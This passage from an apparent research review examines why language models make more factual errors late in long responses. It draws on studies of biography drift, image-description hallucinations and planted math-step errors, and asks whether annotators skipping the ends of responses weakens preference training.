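The same pattern appears when models write biographies from memory, without a source document. *Know When To Stop* (2024) reports that they tend to state correct facts first and then "drift away" into incorrect ones. The researchers observed this in Llama 2 70B, a base model without chat training, before extending the work to six other models, including GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2.

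In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length, and automatically checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the share fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

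Early mistakes could cause later ones. To test this, the researchers changed a fact in a biography's first sentence and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they moved Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In ordinary biographies, one unsupported fact made the next slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of around 0.1, but the effect didn't extend past the next fact. A date of birth is a mild test, though, because little else in a biography depends on it, and a wrong profession might cause more errors.

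The researchers also tested whether the amount of preceding text affected accuracy, and found little difference. They asked for a section of varying length on the person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section was 92.5% accurate after about 100 words of early life and 92.3% after about 400. Using personal life as the first topic made no clear difference either.

The remaining possibility was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones later. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For the pair early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with single topics and 88.3% with split ones. The other two pairs gave similar gains, up to 2.9 points. They conclude that this "facts exhaustion" is the main cause.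 Their evidence supports this explanation better than the alternatives, but it comes from one model and one kind of writing.

Much of the decline in their figures happens early. First sentences were 97.1% accurate and second sentences 92.0%, while all sentences after the first averaged 90.8%. First sentences usually give a person's profession and date of birth, which are easy to get right. Errors can therefore become more common after the opening without being concentrated at the end.

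Research on image descriptions suggests a similar cause. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, had three models describe 500 photographs and found that the models mentioned objects that weren't in the picture more often late in the text. The researchers then cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made these errors appear earlier, and adding more description to the prompt moved them earlier still, probably because the models had fewer real objects left to mention.

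Both changes moved the errors without altering how the models had been trained, so an error's position in a response is a poor guide to what feedback the model received. The amount of accurate material the model has left may matter more.

Early mistakes seem to matter more in image descriptions than in GPT-4o's biographies. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that removing invented objects from the second sentence made them less common in later sentences. One reason could be that objects suggest one another. A model that has invented a dining table may go on to add chairs, while a wrong date of birth suggests nothing about a person's career. Feedback on an early sentence could therefore prevent some late errors.

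### Errors planted in reasoning

In mathematics, longer solutions also fail more often. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that Qwen2.5-7B solved 98.9% of two-step grade-school problems, 94.1% of five-step problems, and 67.2% of the 58 eight-step problems. If every step in a solution were equally likely to go wrong, the error rates per step would be 0.6%, 1.2% and 4.8%. But longer problems are also harder, and the totals don't show which step failed.

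Their main experiment measures how much harm an error does once made. They took the model's correct solutions, changed a number slightly or replaced an operator with its opposite, and had the model continue from the altered step. The table shows how far final accuracy fell.

| Change | Steps in the solution | Altered step | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 2 | 14.6 |
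| Number | 4 | 3 | 29.6 |
| Number | 4 | 4 | 51.7 |
| Operator | 2 | 2 | 44.0 |
| Operator | 3 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Operator | 3 | 3 | 56.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call this "late-stage fragility". They propose that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and less able to detect mistakes. A simpler explanation is that an error in the last step leaves little text in which to correct it. An altered operator in step 2 caused a drop of 44.0 points when that was the last step, but 17.9 when another step followed. Whether a step is last therefore seems to matter more than whether it is second or third.

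The results are also inconsistent. An appendix to the same work gives the drops for altered numbers as 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, so position had almost no effect there. It doesn't explain why these figures differ from those in the table. The claim that late errors do more harm therefore needs support from other studies.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the opposite pattern. They also altered one step in solutions that had reached the right answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The problems included grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and hard reasoning puzzles. Gemma 2 9B got the final answer wrong in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through the solution, 27.4% when it was halfway through, and 22.5% when it was three-quarters of the way through.

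The number of steps left to write also complicates this comparison. With one or two steps left, 19.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 41.0% with nine or more. Among cases with three or four steps left, the share of wrong answers was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, so the steady decline disappeared.

Difficulty matters even more. Planted errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the mathematics cases and 40.9% of the hard puzzles. The late cases with three or four steps left included many hard puzzles, which helps explain their high rate of wrong answers. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they didn't have enough data to fully separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty.

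The two studies also differ in what counts as "late". Jia and Mu altered steps no later than three-quarters of the way through, so the model usually had more reasoning to write. Zhang and colleagues found their largest drops when they altered the last step. This difference explains much of the conflict, but not all. In the four-step solutions, the drop was twice as large when step 3 was altered as when step 2 was, although neither was the last step. Gemma, by contrast, nearly always recovered from altered steps in grade-school mathematics. The studies used different models and different ways of altering numbers, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

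A third study suggests that the wording of the last step can make an error's position seem to matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models complete solutions to grade-school problems and asked for the answer. Changing numbers and operators in the final third of the solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while changes in the first or middle third did not lower it. But the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and changes in the final third altered that line too. When Garcia removed the line and kept the reasoning, changes there lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, compared with 76 before.

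The effect reversed on problems whose solutions didn't restate the answer at the end. Changes in the first third of these solutions cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%, while changes in the final third cut it only to 70%. In another test, Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95% of the time when only the reasoning was wrong, but 40% of the time when only the answer line was wrong. Following a wrong answer line seems to be largely a weakness of small models, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so only 1% of the time.

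In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, answer lines could have affected the result for last steps, since the last step in their sample solution states the answer. Their models continued unfinished solutions, whereas Garcia's read finished ones, but a model that has just written "the total is 115" may still repeat 115 as its answer.

All three experiments measure what happens after a mistake. They don't measure how often models make mistakes late in a solution, but they do bear on whether coarse feedback would catch those mistakes. If a mistake in the last step changes the final answer, a program that checks only the answer will mark the solution wrong. In the pens example, it would reject response B because of the 81. The program can miss an earlier mistake if the model recovers and reaches the right answer. In mathematics, feedback on the outcome may therefore be better at catching late errors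 than early ones.

### From skipped endings to late errors

Chatbot responses often have no answer that a program can check, so the proposed explanation has a better chance there. It consists of several links, and the evidence for them varies:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Annotators skip the ends of responses. | Recordings of people reading support this, though some people read short responses to the end and then reread them. |
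| A fault near the end affects the preference less than the same fault near the beginning. | No direct test. Reward models trained on first halves do about as well as those trained on full responses, but AI models supplied most of those labels. |
| Training on such preferences removes fewer late errors than early ones. | No test found. |
| Trained models make more errors late in long responses. | Several studies support this, but other causes explain it at least as well. |

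Even if many annotators skip the ending, a fault there doesn't escape punishment completely. Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains an error. Judges who read the error reject that response, and the others choose at random. If a share $\rho$ of judges read it, the response without the error wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

and a reward model that learns this rate under the Bradley-Terry formula will separate the two scores by

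$$\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If 90% of judges read an error near the beginning, the better response wins 95% of the time, and the score gap is 2.9 points. If only half read the same error near the end, the better response wins 75% of the time, and the gap is 1.1 points. Training would still discourage the late error, but less strongly. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so a weak signal would take more data to learn.

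The training method also affects how strongly the reward changes late text. DPO tends to change the first few tokens most, whatever the judge objected to. In reinforcement learning with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a constant value estimate, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the last token's penalty. If the reward model scores a response lower for a late fault, this method could therefore penalize the ending more than the beginning. A good value estimate or a group method would distribute the penalty differently.

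Skipping also can't weaken feedback from AI judges, though they may still give endings less weight.

If the model has run out of reliable facts, better feedback on the ending wouldn't supply new ones, but it could teach the model to stop sooner, express doubt or look something up. That would reduce late errors, but it wouldn't show that they had happened because judges skipped the endings.

### Errors before and after preference training

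The most direct test would count a model's errors by position in the response, before and after preference training. If annotators' skipping of later text affects training, it should reduce early errors more than late ones. A brief search found no study that does this.

The base version of Llama 2 drifts, which is evidence against feedback being the original cause. *Know When To Stop* also reports a drift score of 77.1% for the chat version. Scores for all six additional models ranged from 76.8% to 79.5%, even though their share of correct facts ranged from 25% to 54%. The similar scores suggest that drift is widespread, but they don't show whether preference training strengthened or weakened it.

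The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is LongWriter, one of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tested. Its developers trained a Llama 3.1 model on long texts and then used DPO. Here are its scores next to those of the standard Llama 3.1 chat model:

| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
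| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

LongWriter's problem with late errors is smaller or larger than Llama's depending on what counts as late. The gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 to 6.5 points, but the gap between the first three fifths and the last two grew from about 6 to about 14.5 points, because the beginning improved and the fourth fifth got worse. The proposed explanation predicts the second result, but this is very weak evidence because LongWriter's summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times Llama's 834, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the earlier training on long texts.

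Other studies measure factual errors before and after training without separating them by position. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO often made models less accurate. The hallucination rate rose from 0.182 to 0.238 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.072 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers attribute this to preferences that reward fluent, confident responses whether or not they are correct. When they added a margin that takes factual accuracy into account, the rate fell for every model they tested, including from 0.424 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B. The margin applies to a whole pair of responses, so accuracy can improve without anyone marking where the errors are.

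A before-and-after test would also have to control for length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that more factual responses tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to write much shorter answers. A model that learned to stop after two paragraphs would make no errors in the fifth, even if it had become no better at writing long responses. To limit this, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less.

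### Whether finer feedback reduces late errors

Feedback on individual sentences can reduce errors overall. Peng and colleagues had a model write several versions of the next sentence of an image description, and two object detectors checked whether the objects mentioned in each version were in the picture. They paired a version that contained invented objects with one that didn't, added an accurate sentence to the description, and repeated the process for the next sentence. Training on these pairs reduced invented objects by about 92% on one test and 65% on another. Those figures cover whole descriptions, so they don't show whether later sentences improved more than earlier ones.

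*HII-DPO* (2026) uses similar pairs of image descriptions. The two descriptions are identical until one sentence, which is accurate in one and contains an invented object in the other. The pairs are meant to avoid penalizing true statements, which is a reason for more precise feedback but not specifically for feedback on endings.

The same search found no study showing that step or sentence feedback reduces late errors in particular. Labels that stop at the first error would be a poor way to test this, since they leave out later mistakes. A better test would label every sentence and measure errors separately in each part of the response.

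Researchers could test whether judges contribute to late errors by skipping the ends of responses. They would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of long responses. For one copy, judges would read both responses in full and answer a question about the last paragraph before choosing. For the other, judges would see only the first half of each response, though training would use the full text. If skipping matters, the second copy should make more errors than the first late in its responses, but about as many early on. The researchers would need to compare responses of the same length and count the model's late errors before training.
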